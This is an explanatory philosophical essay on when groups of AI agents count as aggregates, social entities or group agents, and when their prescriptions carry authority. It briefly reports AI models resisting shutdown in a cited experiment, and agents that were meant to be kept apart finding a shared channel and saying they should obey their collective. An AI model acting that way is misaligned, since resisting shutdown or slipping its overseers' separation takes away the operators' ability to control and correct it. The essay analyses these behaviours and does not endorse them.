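# When a collective of AI agents counts as an agent or an authority

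## The two questions and the terms they need

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions over many steps. Developers often run such agents in groups, whose members vote, divide up work and settle into common habits. Philosophers have long asked two questions about human groups that also apply to these. The first is whether a group is a sum of its members, a social structure with effects of its own, or an agent in its own right, as a company may be. The second is whether anything the group prescribes has authority over its members, either because they do obey it or because they ought to.

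Both questions became practical in July 2026, when roughly 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a shared message board and built a society on it. The AI-testing organisation METR reported this in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One agent wrote in its reasoning "We should obey collective", which Grinbaum (2026) reads in *The Hermon Moment* as a sign of social authority among machines.

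### From a tally to a team

A hundred copies of one language model each work alone on the same mathematics problem, and a few lines of ordinary code count the final answers and return the most common one. Majority voting over many attempts is the standard approach in competition mathematics, according to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026). *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) notes that developers increasingly use fixed panels of models for fact checking and code review. The hundred copies form an aggregate, which is a group described only by a summary of its members' separate outputs, such as a majority or an average. The list of answers and the counting rule describe this group completely.

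*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes an experiment in which agents met in pairs, picked a name from a fixed pool and saw whether their partner had picked the same one. The instructions didn't specify which name to use, yet the populations came to share one. When the pool was the letters F and J, populations settled on F in 24 of 40 runs; when it was Q and M, they settled on M in all 40. A shared name like this is a convention, meaning a regularity that each member follows because the others do, where another regularity would have served as well. M counts as a convention even though populations that always settle on it hardly seem free to choose Q, because Q would have worked equally well had the others used it.

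An agent that joins such a population late finds the name already in use and does badly if it uses any other. The population is therefore more than an aggregate. It contains an emergent social entity, which is a lasting pattern of roles, conventions and commitments that members produce together and that then shapes what they do. Such an entity need not have aims of its own. A single shared name is about the smallest possible example. Queues and markets are larger ones, and Grinbaum points out that they constrain individuals even though they exist only through what those individuals do. Grinbaum calls the message-board society "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation", which is a good description of this middle position.

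A team of agents that writes software can have even more structure. A planner draws up a work plan, workers carry out the pieces and return feedback, and the planner revises the plan and delegates again until the result is right. Weber (2026) calls this arrangement planner-executor in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*. Suppose the team also records its goals and what it takes to be true about the code, and adopts a change only when two of three reviewers approve. We might then say that the team itself believes there is a fault in the code and wants it gone. If that is literally true, the team is a group agent (or corporate agent), meaning a group that has its own representations and goals and acts on them coherently. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, summarises the philosopher Christian List's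 account of agency. On this account, an agent must have states that encode how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to interact with the world on the basis of both. List thinks firms, courts and states qualify.

Philosophers dispute how much organisation a group needs to count as an agent. For the software team, the answer depends a good deal on which members make the decisions. If the planner makes all of them, it is simpler to describe the team as one agent with helpers, and the "team's goals" are just the planner's.

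The same programs can move from one category to another. If the hundred copies read one another's drafts for a week, they may develop a shared notation. If they are given a joint goal, a ledger of accepted results and a rule for adding to it, there is a case for calling them a group agent, although the underlying model has not changed.

### What an AI agent is, and how many there are

"AI agent" has no settled definition. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, notes in *Agentic AI* (2026) that an OECD report of February 2026 lists around ten. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an agent as a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them somewhat independently, using tools where the goal calls for them. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) is stricter. It requires a closed loop in which the system observes, updates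 its state, chooses an action, takes it, and lets the outcome affect what it does next, so a single call to a model does not qualify. Weber's definition is broader and includes any component that turns a prompt into a response.

Whether the hundred copies are a group of agents depends on the definition. Under the closed-loop definition, a copy that only writes one answer is not an agent, so the tally adds up outputs and there is no group of agents. Under Weber's, every copy qualifies, but Weber also holds that an agent's identity comes from its prompt and that the model behind it is in principle interchangeable. A hundred copies with the same prompt then look like one agent invoked a hundred times. The closed-loop definition is more useful for thinking about groups, since only a system that takes in outcomes can respond to what other agents do.

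*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) defines a multi-agent system as a set of agents, a communication topology (who can send messages to whom) and a function that routes sub-goals among them. This definition suits designed teams, even those without a centre, because agents that divide the work through votes, auctions or a shared blackboard still follow some routing rule. It suits the society of July 2026 less well, because nobody had planned the channel or the division of labour. To cover groups that form by themselves, the definition has to drop the routing function and keep the agents and whatever lets them reach each other.

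Then comes the question of number. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a user who lets an assistant speed up the home internet connection, whereupon the assistant spawns seventeen copies of itself. Are the copies one agent or seventeen? With people the question hardly comes up, since they arrive one to a body. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out what one might count in the case of language models:

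- The model, meaning the function that an architecture and its weights define. All seventeen copies are then one, along with every other conversation the model is having anywhere. The philosopher David Chalmers objects that a model is an abstraction, that it does not change during a conversation, and that it behaves too differently across contexts to have one character.
- The physical instance, meaning the hardware. But a provider may process successive turns of one conversation in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip can serve many conversations at once.
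- The virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing takes place.
- The thread, meaning a chain of virtual instances that take over the same conversation from one another. Chalmers prefers this, because a service may switch models halfway through.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates, arguing that too little carries over from one processing step to the next for anything to persist through a conversation except the transcript and the similarity of the weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on its earlier processing, carries forward far more than a transcript could. They still consider the virtual instance a strong candidate, alongside two new ones that involve the persona a model adopts.

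The virtual instance has an advantage for studying groups because investigators can count runs. METR counted them, with each transcript covering a single agent's run. Its 1,200 agents came from more than one model. Agents with the same task teamed up with their "exact duplicates", but one of them picked a new name to distinguish itself from an earlier agent with that task.

Arbel and colleagues count agents by their goals instead. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If each is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one, because Betty can still act for both when only Anna is punished. Copies of an AI with the same goals would therefore count as one agent, even across many runs.

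This seems right as an account of deterrence, but it causes trouble as a way of counting a group's members, because a group that pursued one set of goals perfectly would have no separate members. It is also hard to apply. If each copy wants to be the one that helps the user, seventeen copies with identical instructions have seventeen goals, and two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

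There is little evidence on whether models treat a copy as "me". Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI risk research group, told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again after a shutdown. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told this. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models are concerned about their copies, but the warning also stressed that the shutdown was final, which alone may have increased the resistance. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) tests the question more directly by telling a model that an identical deployment exists elsewhere and asking whether it considers that deployment to be itself.

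A tally calls for a different count again, of how much independent information the copies supply. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts, then $N$ attempts are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. *Model Capability Dominates* gives the example of $\rho = 0.3$, where eight attempts come to 2.6 votes. A hundred attempts come to only 3.3, and no number of further copies gets past $1/\rho$, which is about 3.33. The loss can be large in practice. A panel of nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had the worth of 2.18. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where language models emulated individual voters, Anthropic's model Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for over 99% of them, so that extra runs added almost nothing. Still, a low number here does not reduce the number of agents. Two sisters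 who always vote alike are two voters.

### Reasons and authority

Whether a group's prescriptions have authority is a question about reasons, and the word "reason" has two senses. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, even if nobody acts on it. A motivating reason is the consideration, good or bad, on which an agent acted. For example, a traveller runs to platform 4 because a friend has texted that the train leaves from there, but it actually leaves from platform 9. Her motivating reason for running to platform 4 is that, as she supposes, the train leaves from there. She has a normative reason to go to platform 9, but she doesn't know it.

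According to Fourie's summary, the philosopher Donald Davidson held that an agent's primary reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude and a belief, which together cause the action and make sense of it. For example, a traveller goes to platform 4 because she wants to catch a train and believes it is there. Her belief may be false, so explaining why someone acted does not show that the action was worth taking. Observers of AI agents often have a written trace of the reasoning. Grinbaum treats these traces as records of the reasons an agent states, which may not be what caused its behaviour.

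Authority divides in the same way. A de facto authority is a source whose directives people (or programs) in fact treat as binding. A legitimate authority is one whose directives its subjects ought to treat as binding. If a man in a reflective vest waves cars into a side street, and the drivers turn because they take his signal as binding rather than as advice, he has de facto authority over them. If he is a prankster, he has no legitimate authority. A police officer who has the right to direct traffic, but whom all the drivers ignore, has legitimate authority without de facto authority.

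A claim of de facto authority concerns motivating reasons, and a claim of legitimate authority concerns normative ones. The vocabulary in writing on AI collectives can hide this distinction. Grinbaum calls the message-board society "normatively effective" because agents treated its prescriptions as reasons, and adds that this implies no legitimacy. The record in such a case is evidence only of motivating reasons. Grinbaum also sets a rather low bar for authority, requiring only that an agent treat a prescription as a reason for action. A friend's advice meets that standard even though nobody has to obey it.

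### Four combinations

What a group is does not settle whether its prescriptions bind anyone, and everyday examples fill all four cells:

| | What it prescribes binds you | What it prescribes does not bind you |
|---|---|---|
| **It is an agent** | A court | A rival company |
| **It is not an agent** | A queue, a language | A crowd on a street |

A rival company has plans, a budget and a view of the market, but its instructions to its staff don't bind you. A court is an agent on List's account, and its judgment binds the parties. A queue has no aims and makes no decisions, but you should still go to the back of it. English has no aims either, but a speaker who gives its words private meanings will struggle to be understood. A crowd on the street is what the philosopher Virginia Held called a random collection. In a discussion of moral responsibility, she contrasted this with a collective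 that has a decision procedure.

"Binds" in the table covers both kinds of authority, and even within a single cell one kind can be present without the other. For example, people may obey the court of an occupying army that has no right to judge them. The bottom left cell is open to the objection that directives may need someone to issue them. If they do, a queue cannot have authority in the strict sense, which would require an agent, and the two questions are not wholly independent. But a rule can bind without an issuer, and for a member of a collective that is often what matters.

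A vote count can be binding even if the voters do not form a group agent. If a bank's operator rules that a payment goes out only when most of a hundred copies approve it, the payment software has to follow the count because of the operator's rule. The software team with its planner and three reviewers might meet every condition for a group agent, but its plan still would not bind an agent that worked for someone else.

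## Philosophical arguments about when a group is an agent

Most philosophers who believe in group agents first ask what makes anything an agent, and then which groups qualify. Christian List and Philip Pettit do this in their book *Group Agency* (2011), where the motivating example is a small robot that scans a table for bottles and cups lying on their sides and stands them up. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) contrasts the robot with a sunflower. The sunflower also achieves an end reliably, since it keeps facing the sun, but it only has to adjust to a change of angle. The robot has to move differently for tall bottles and squat cups at different distances, which it can do only if it forms some record of what is on the table and that record guides its movements.

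### Beliefs, goals and coherence

The robot meets List's three conditions for agency because it has representations, a goal and a capacity to act on them. List (2021) gives a more everyday example in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Someone believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. The belief and the desire explain why the person went there and show why doing so made sense.

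A company can have equivalents of all this. Its sales forecast may serve as its view of the market, and its annual target as its goal. It acts when the forecast falls short of the target and staff cut prices, as company policy requires. The account does not require the company to have feelings or a single place where its thinking happens.

The account does require coherence. An agent must reliably form beliefs from what it encounters and reliably act in ways that serve its goals, given those beliefs. Pettit allows for lapses. The robot is still an agent if odd lighting misleads it or it knocks a cup off the table. A group's attitudes must also be connected closely enough that a change in one leads to suitable changes in the others, even as members leave and new ones join. A firm that learns its only supplier has gone bankrupt but still promises deliveries for next week has failed to update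 its attitudes, whoever is running the sales desk.

Coherence is harder for groups than for robots, because majority votes can contradict one another even when each member is consistent. To reach a usable view, a group sometimes has to settle on one that few of its members hold. List and Pettit take this as a sign that the group has a mind of its own.

### The intentional stance

People often explain behaviour by supposing that something has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. He contrasted it with the physical stance, which explains things by causes and natural laws. The physical stance works better for a volcano, but a dog waiting at a closed door is better explained from the intentional stance. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict usefully and in abundance from the intentional stance is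 by definition an intentional system.

List accepts the test but treats successful prediction only as evidence that something has the states and capacities that make it an agent. A team of AI agents may post "we have decided to delay the release" because its language model reproduces the style of such announcements, and a reader who takes the sentence at face value may even predict the next few messages correctly. On List's view, examining the system could still show that nothing in it corresponds to a decision.

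List also argues that group agency is more than a metaphor, because our best social theories can't explain what certain organised groups do without treating them as agents. If we can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have provisional grounds for thinking it really has that property. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields for the same reason. Economists model the firm as a single actor that maximises profit, and List thinks some firms may fit that description better than any human being does. The argument doesn't cover groups whose behaviour can be fully explained by the agency of their members. Workers on strike, for example, share an aim and produce a joint effect, but List attributes the agency to the individual workers. A group with internal conflicts can still count as an agent if an observer needs to treat it as one to explain its overall behaviour.

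Much depends on what "can't" means here. Physicists really can't do without fields, but an economist might treat a firm as one actor only because following ten thousand employees would take too long. In that case, calling the firm an agent would be a convenience. Most objections to List and Pettit start from this distinction.

### Pettit's five elements

The first of the five elements is what Pettit calls purposive flexibility, the ability to work out what to do in new situations. A group can act together without it. For example, a child is drowning off a beach, and nobody there can reach it alone, but everyone can see that a human chain would work, and enough people join in to save the child. Pettit does not count them as a group agent, because nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the same people had been out hiking and the child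 had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. A church or a corporation, by contrast, has procedures for deciding what to do in situations it has not met before.

The next is the acquiescence of the members. A beehive behaves much like a single agent, but bees play their parts more or less mechanically. Pettit thinks people can't do that, because others can ask them to answer for whatever they do for a group. A human group agent therefore needs members who knowingly go along with what it requires of them and accept that the others will do their parts too. Members don't have to be keen, or even to have had a real choice. A packer who works only for the wage, and who took the job because the alternative was hunger, is a member so long as she foresees that her packing helps the company do what it does.

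AI agents fall somewhere between the bee and the packer. An agent looks more like the packer if it reads its instructions, understands what project they serve and could decline them, and more like the bee if it only receives a fragment of text and returns another. Beelike agents might still form a group agent, because Pettit accepts that hives are group agents of a different sort. But we can't assume that every group agent needs its members' acquiescence just because human groups do.

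According to Pettit, the members acquiesce in an authorized voice, an idea he takes from Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes thought that a company of merchants could become an agent by appointing one spokesman and acting on what he said. Because the members have agreed to act on the spokesman's words, those words give the company its attitudes rather than describe attitudes it already had. Pettit admits that when a single person fills this role, we could equally well describe the result as one powerful individual with many assistants.

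Most groups have no such dictator and have to construct a voice. Hobbes thought that a majority vote on each issue would be enough, but the results can contradict each other. Pettit's simplest remedy is a straw vote. The members vote on an issue and then check the result against what they have already decided. If it fits, they adopt it for the time being. If it doesn't, they find the smallest set of decisions that conflict and discuss which of them to give up, including old ones. They could also hand the checking to a committee. However they resolve the conflict, at least one group view will differ from the majority's, so the group can't derive its views from its members' views one issue at a time. If the members refuse to compromise, the group fails as an agent and may have to dissolve.

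The last element is a capacity for commitment. Suppose a friend says she intends to come to dinner and then stays at home. She could excuse herself by saying that she had misread her own mind, or that she had changed it since. In Pettit's terms, she *avows* an intention if she gives up the first excuse in advance, and *pledges* it if she gives up both. A group's official voice avows whatever it expresses, because the voice determines what the group thinks and so the group can't claim to have misread its own mind. The group can also pledge an intention when the trust it would gain is valuable enough to make it keep its word. It can't pledge a belief this way, because new evidence might change that belief. Pettit thinks that the first four elements are strictly enough for group agency and that this one comes with them, but a group that couldn't commit itself would have trouble dealing with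 creditors, customers or staff.

Commitment also matters to how we tell whether a group is an agent. Pettit argues in *How to tell if a group is an agent* that, in practice, only evidence from interpersonal dealings can show that it is. We make contracts with the group, complain to it, and see whether it keeps its commitments. This is plausible for companies, since most people learn that a bank is one actor when they dispute a charge. The claim needs some care with AI, because a language model will readily produce a promise on behalf of "the team". A customer would have to check whether the promise reaches the other agents and changes what they do later.

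### French, Rovane and self-maintenance

Peter French proposed an older and simpler test in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), under which a corporation is an agent if it has an internal decision structure. This structure consists of a chart of positions, which shows who may decide what and who answers to whom, and a set of rules by which people recognise a decision as the corporation's own. The corporation acts when three directors sign a contract in the way the rules prescribe, but not when the same three agree over lunch to sell the building. Pettit thinks this structure is broadly what he and List mean by a group's organisation.

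French's test is easy to apply, since the answer is often in the company's documents. It is also easier to pass than List and Pettit's. A board might follow its rules exactly and still, month after month, approve a budget that makes the previous month's plan impossible. Such a board passes French's test because it has a decision structure and makes decisions, but it fails List and Pettit's because nobody could predict it by asking what it believes and wants.

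Carol Rovane starts instead from rational unity. She holds that an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to a single rational point of view, that is, to bring together all the relevant considerations, resolve the conflicts among them and act on the result. This unity always takes effort and will. People can achieve it across a group, within one human life or within only part of a life, in which case one human being might contain more than one agent. Rovane therefore thinks List and Pettit's position is unstable, because they accept group agents but still regard individual human beings as the natural persons.

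Her view suits AI agents well, because they have no bodies that we might count instead. Seventeen copies of an assistant would be one agent if they pooled what they knew and settled their conflicts from a common point of view, and seventeen agents if each settled only its own conflicts. A shared goal would not be enough to make them one agent. Two copies that both want a faster internet connection still have separate points of view if they never take account of each other's findings. It is harder to say how much pooling is needed, since no large organisation uses everything its members know in every decision.

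Enactive philosophers take a more demanding view, modeling agency on living things. A cell takes in food and rebuilds its membrane, and things can go well or badly for it because its activity keeps it in existence. On this view, an agent must actively sustain itself. A shop that earns its rent and replaces staff who leave arguably does this, but List and Pettit's robot does not, because it takes no action when its battery runs down.

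Self-maintenance seems too strict as a condition for being an agent at all. A commission of inquiry gathers evidence, weighs it, settles on findings, publishes them and then closes down as planned. It makes no effort to survive, yet it would be odd to deny that it investigated anything. The self-maintenance test does capture something the other tests neglect, since an entity with nothing at stake in its own future has little reason to keep its promises.

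### Objections that start from the members

A group that has an authorized spokesman may be an agent in some sense, but anyone who knows the spokesman's mind already knows the group's. List and Pettit call this position redundant realism, because it holds that group agents exist but add nothing to the individuals involved. They reply that a coherent group often can't copy its members' views, so facts about the group don't easily reduce to facts about its members.

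*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that the answer doesn't follow from the two facts List and Pettit rely on. The first is that a group must often believe what few of its members believe. The second is that its belief on one question must often depend on what members think about other questions. Neither fact makes the group unpredictable. Suppose a club admits a candidate if most members think she is qualified and most think there is room. An observer who knows this rule and how each member will vote on the two questions can predict the club's decision with certainty, even if few members would have admitted her themselves.

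This seems to defeat the claim that nobody could in principle derive the group's attitudes from those of its members. But List and Pettit can still appeal to their comparison with neurons. A person may want coffee on two mornings while her neurons are in quite different states, and "she wanted coffee" explains both trips to the café. A firm may likewise hold to a policy while its staff change and their opinions shift. Citing the policy then connects cases that would seem unrelated if we only listed individual opinions. So we may have reason to include group agents in our explanations even if a sufficiently patient observer could do without them.

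How a group agent could begin is also a puzzle. Pettit has written that a set of individuals becomes a group agent when it gets its act together and starts to reason as a group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, points out that this sounds like something an agent would do, so the group would have to be an agent already. The element of acquiescence seems to offer a solution, because each founder can decide separately to follow the club's rules if the others do, without the club having to do anything first. The puzzle hardly arises for a team of AI agents if a developer wrote the rules beforehand, though it may return for groups that organise themselves.

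Other critics hold that group agents are fictions. In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, Pettit (2014) rejects three versions of this view. In the expressive version, "the party is angry" is shorthand for saying that its members are angry. In the pragmatic version, the agency belongs to whoever represents the group, and we ascribe it to the group for convenience or to lend its acts more weight. In the theoretical version, a scholar of international relations may model a country as a player with beliefs and desires while thinking that only people have them. Pettit replies that a group's attitudes can differ from its members' attitudes, so statements about the group are not shorthand for statements about its members. He also argues that if treating a group as an agent really explains what it does, its agency is not fictional.

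In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) answers Pettit by looking at what members do when they can foresee how their votes will combine. Whoever sets the agenda can decide whether a group votes on a conclusion or on the premises behind it, and the two methods can give opposite results from the same opinions. Voters can also misstate their opinions. In one of Moen's cases, adapted here to a leaking roof, a library board of three must vote on whether the roof leaks and on whether a leak would require the building to close. If most members say yes to each, the library closes. All three know that the roof leaks, but two of them think a leak is no reason to close and care most about staying open. Neither knows how the other will vote on the second question, so to be safe each votes that the roof does not leak. The board now officially holds that the roof does not leak, which none of its members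 believes.

The board got it wrong even though the evidence was in plain view. This is baffling if we treat the board as a single agent, but it makes sense once we consider what the two members wanted. Moen concludes that the real agents are the individuals. List and Pettit had compared members to neurons and described them as the group's eyes and ears, but members, unlike neurons or eyes, have their own aims and can lie to achieve them. In another paper, Moen makes the same argument against the claim that ascribing agency to groups helps us predict them.

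The library board shows that we can misunderstand a group if we ignore its members, but it is less clear that it shows groups are never agents. A man who dreads the doctor may talk himself out of noticing a lump, and we explain this by his conflicting motives without concluding that he was never an agent. Moen also relies on Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite's theorem that any procedure for choosing among three or more outcomes is open to manipulation unless one person dictates the result. This means that under some combination of opinions, somebody could gain by voting insincerely. How often members know enough to do this, and want to, depends on the group.

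Pettit's 2014 paper came before Moen's objection, so it can't be a reply to it. But in the later *Five elements*, Pettit notes that the members remain ultimately in charge and that group agency was never supposed to take power away from them. If so, Pettit can accept what Moen has shown. They still disagree about whether a group must control its own views independently of its members to count as an agent. Moen thinks it must, because otherwise our explanations would have no need of group agency. That requirement looks too strong, because a policy that the members made and could undo may still explain a great deal while it is in place.

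Kirk Ludwig, finally, argues that group action reduces to what individuals do together. On his reading, "the neighbours lifted a car" means that there was one event, the car's going up, and each neighbour contributed to it. The sentence can be true without the group being a further agent. This seems right for the neighbours, and List and Pettit would agree, as they would about the chain of bathers. They disagree with Ludwig about institutions, to which he extends his analysis by way of roles. When a spokesperson signs for a company, her signature counts as the company's act because the people involved accept that it does. This explains well what it is for a company to sign something, but not why the company signs one contract and turns down another. The company's standing goals and forecasts may be the best available explanation of that choice.

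### Groups as artificial intelligence

If agency depends on how a system functions, it should not matter what the system is made of. List concludes that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence in which the hardware is social. Humans are made of biological parts, robots of electronic parts, and firms of people who follow procedures. A fleet of AI agents has electronic members and a social organisation. We therefore have to ask separately whether each member is an agent and whether the fleet is one, because a yes to either question does not imply a yes to the other.

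List acknowledges a limit to the parallel. People make up a company, and what it thinks and does depends entirely on what they think and do, whereas people only cause an AI system to exist, by designing it and switching it on. A fleet's AI members make up the fleet as employees make up a firm, while its developers are outside it, rather like parents. List uses the comparison with parents to explain why developers need not be responsible for everything the system later does.

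List argues that an agent must meet three further conditions to be responsible. It must be able to judge what is right and wrong and respond to those judgments, it must have the information it needs to judge its options (or reasonable access to it), and it must have control over which option it takes. A cat acts on its goals but fails the first condition. A well-run corporation may meet all three, because it can have an ethics committee whose findings change what the corporation does, and outsiders can challenge it with reasons.

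The 1987 sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which killed almost two hundred people, shows why people might want to hold a group responsible. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but no individual was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap and thinks that blaming the company itself might have closed it. He warns, though, against inferring from the gap that the group is responsible. An entity must first meet the conditions for responsibility, and a hurricane doesn't meet them even when it does enormous damage for which nobody is to blame.

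Members can still be responsible when their group is. List holds people to account if they knowingly carried out the act, authorized it, or designed the organisation that produced it. For AI, he proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if the systems meet the conditions for responsibility or a human or company takes on full liability for them. When he wrote this in 2021, he judged that no existing system came close to moral agency. Language models can now produce long arguments about right and wrong, so the harder question is whether their conclusions govern their behaviour.

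List separates consciousness from agency. In his view, an entity can have beliefs and goals in the functional sense, and can even be morally responsible, without having any experience. He thinks that only beings with at least the potential for experience can matter for their own sake. Groups don't qualify, he argues, because consciousness seems to require dense, fast feedback of the kind found in the mammalian brain, and corporations have nothing similar. This argument draws on integrated information theory, one of several competing theories of consciousness. List grants that a collective like the one the philosopher Ned Block imagined, in which the people of a vast nation each play the part of one neuron, might conceivably be conscious, but no actual company resembles it. A fleet of AI agents could exchange messages far faster than a company's staff, but conscious members would not by themselves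 make the fleet conscious, just as conscious employees don't make a firm conscious.

### Companies before the law

The law treated groups as single actors long before philosophers argued about their minds. Pettit notes that medieval jurists discussed guilds, monastic orders and towns in this way. A company today can own a warehouse, hire staff, sign a lease and sue its landlord in its own name. If it breaks the lease, the landlord can claim against the company's assets without working out which employee was at fault.

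List thinks that companies have these rights because the rights are useful to people, not because companies matter in themselves. A university could hardly teach if it could not employ lecturers or own buildings. The same reasoning could justify a legal status for AI systems if it served people's interests. A 2017 report of the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" who must make good the damage they cause. Critics replied that manufacturers wanted to escape responsibility for their machines. List answers that directors remain liable for their own part in what a company does, and that manufacturers would remain liable for their part in what their machines do.

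In 2026, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, who count AI systems by their goals, proposed using the corporation more directly. AI agents would act through companies, so a court would have one stable body to deal with even if the agents behind it copied themselves or merged. Someone defrauded by a swarm of agents can't identify the copy that did it, but could sue a registered company and recover the money from its account. The agents would also have a reason to care who else could spend from that account.

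Such a company would be a legal person whether or not the agents behind it formed a group agent. Under existing law, a shell company with no staff and no plans can own a yacht. Registration would identify whom to sue, but the threat of a fine would deter the system only if something in it took account of losing money. The philosophical tests for group agency are relevant to whether anything does.

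### A planner and its workers

Weber's planner-executor design is a documented case for testing the criteria. A planner delegates work to workers and revises its plan as they report back. Suppose a developer sets up such a fleet, with one planner and a thousand workers, to find and repair faults in a large program.

The fleet has representations, in the plan and the workers' reports, and a goal, which is a program without faults. It can act on both by changing the code. It also has some of the flexibility that the bathers lacked. If a repair breaks another part of the program, the workers report it and the planner assigns new work. The design does not provide for a change of purpose if the customer abandons the product halfway through, but this need not count against the fleet, because Pettit asks only that a group cope with the range of situations it is organised for. The fleet also readily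 passes French's test, since the design specifies who assigns work and who can close a case.

The problem is that the fleet's attitudes are just those of the planner that speaks for it, which makes a group agent redundant. An engineer who wants to know what the fleet will do next can read the planner's notes and ignore the thousand workers. Rovane's test gives the same result, because the unified point of view is the planner's. A worker told only to rewrite one function may not know that there is a project, in which case it doesn't acquiesce in it, even in the packer's thin sense.

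Now suppose the developer reorganises the fleet. It keeps a ledger of its standing decisions and what it has accepted about the program. Three reviewers vote on every change and can overrule the planner, and a separate agent checks each new decision against the ledger. When two decisions conflict, the reviewers see both and choose which to withdraw. This is roughly Pettit's straw vote implemented in software. The workers can also read the ledger and treat its contents as settled when they make repairs.

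One way to test whether a fleet of AI agents has attitudes of its own is to replace the model that acts as its planner. If the fleet still regards the login code as faulty, gives it priority, and refuses the quick fix it rejected last week, then those attitudes belong to the organisation rather than to the old planner, and there is a fair case for calling the fleet a group agent. If the new planner starts afresh and everyone follows, then the fleet was a single assistant acting through many agents, and the change of planner has replaced it with a different assistant.

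Moen's objection could still apply to the reorganised fleet. If two reviewers are also instructed to get the release out by Friday, each may vote that a faulty repair is sound, and the ledger will record a belief that no reviewer holds. To understand the mistake, the engineer has to look at the reviewers' instructions. If the reviewers aim only to judge the repairs correctly, this kind of mistake should be rarer than on a human board, whose members have their own interests. Developers can arrange that more easily than a library can. However, copies of one model may well all miss the same faults, and voting will not catch those.

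The fleet does poorly on commitment. It can announce that an interface will stay unchanged until June, and an entry in the ledger may hold the workers to it. But Pettit's groups keep their pledges because they want others to trust them in the future, and this fleet has less reason to care about that because it shuts down when the program is repaired. It also fails the enactive test. It may restart workers that crash, but the developer pays for the computing and decides when to turn the fleet off.

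If one of the repairs brings down a hospital's booking system, establishing that the fleet is a group agent will not settle who is to blame. Under List's conditions, the fleet would be responsible only if it could recognise that a rushed repair was wrong, had access to the fact that a hospital used the program, and could have held the repair back. The fact that a hospital used the program might be in one worker's report but not in the ledger. The developer who designed the review, the manager who approved the fleet for this program and the engineer who started it would each be responsible for their own part. The hospital would sue the company that runs the fleet, because none of the others is a party to the contract.

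## Social entities that are less than agents

Many groups, such as the speakers of a language, fail every test for group agency but still influence their members. The sociologist Émile Durkheim gave the classic account of this influence in 1895. In English translation, *What is a Social Fact?* (Durkheim, 1982) defines a social fact as a way of acting, thinking or feeling that exists outside any individual's mind and can constrain individuals. Durkheim points out that he did not create the duties of a brother or a citizen. He learned them through his upbringing, and he may have to consult a legal code for the details. The currency and the customs of his profession also function independently of his use of them.

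People who go along with such practices hardly feel any constraint, just as they don't feel the weight of the air. They notice it when they resist. A court may annul what they did or punish them, and people will laugh at them if they dress strangely. Sometimes resistance has consequences even if nobody reacts. In Durkheim's example, a factory owner is free to use the methods of the previous century, but he will go bankrupt if he does.

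Durkheim holds that a social fact is general because it is collective, and not the other way round, so a practice that everyone follows, such as sleeping, isn't necessarily a social fact. The distinction matters for AI agents because a hundred copies of one model may all open their reports with the same phrase without ever having exchanged a message. To find out whether the group produced the habit, we can run some copies in isolation. If they have it too, it probably comes from training. It may still reflect a custom of the people who wrote the training text, but the copies didn't create it together.

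Durkheim also thought that statistics could reveal social facts. He argued that individual circumstances cancel out in a country's marriage rate, and that what remains expresses a state of the collective mind. But individual circumstances also cancel out in a population's average height, which isn't a state of a collective mind. A stable average suggests that something affects many people in the same way, but that could be their diet rather than the group itself. To show that the group is responsible, we need to know how a practice spreads from some members to others.

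### Markets, queues and languages

Durkheim described practices, while the philosopher Stephanie Collins sorts the groups that have them to find out which can bear moral duties. *The Tripartite Model* (Collins 2019) calls a group a collective if its members are committed to a group decision procedure that they operate more or less rationally and that can take account of moral considerations. A state is a collective, and so are three friends at the beach who discuss lunch until they agree. The friends may agree on pizza although none of them wants it, because each is trying to please the others.

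Sunbathers who came separately lie around the friends. They have no procedure, but they may all want to keep some distance between the towels, know that the others want this too, and place their own towels accordingly. Collins calls such a group a coalition. Its members openly share a goal and are disposed to respond to one another in pursuing it. They need never meet, and the conservatives of 1970 and those of 2018 can belong to the same coalition. Any other set of agents is a combination, such as the people in a pub, or you, me and Shakespeare. In the *Precis of Group Duties*, Collins argues that only collectives can bear duties of their own, because a duty requires the ability to make decisions.

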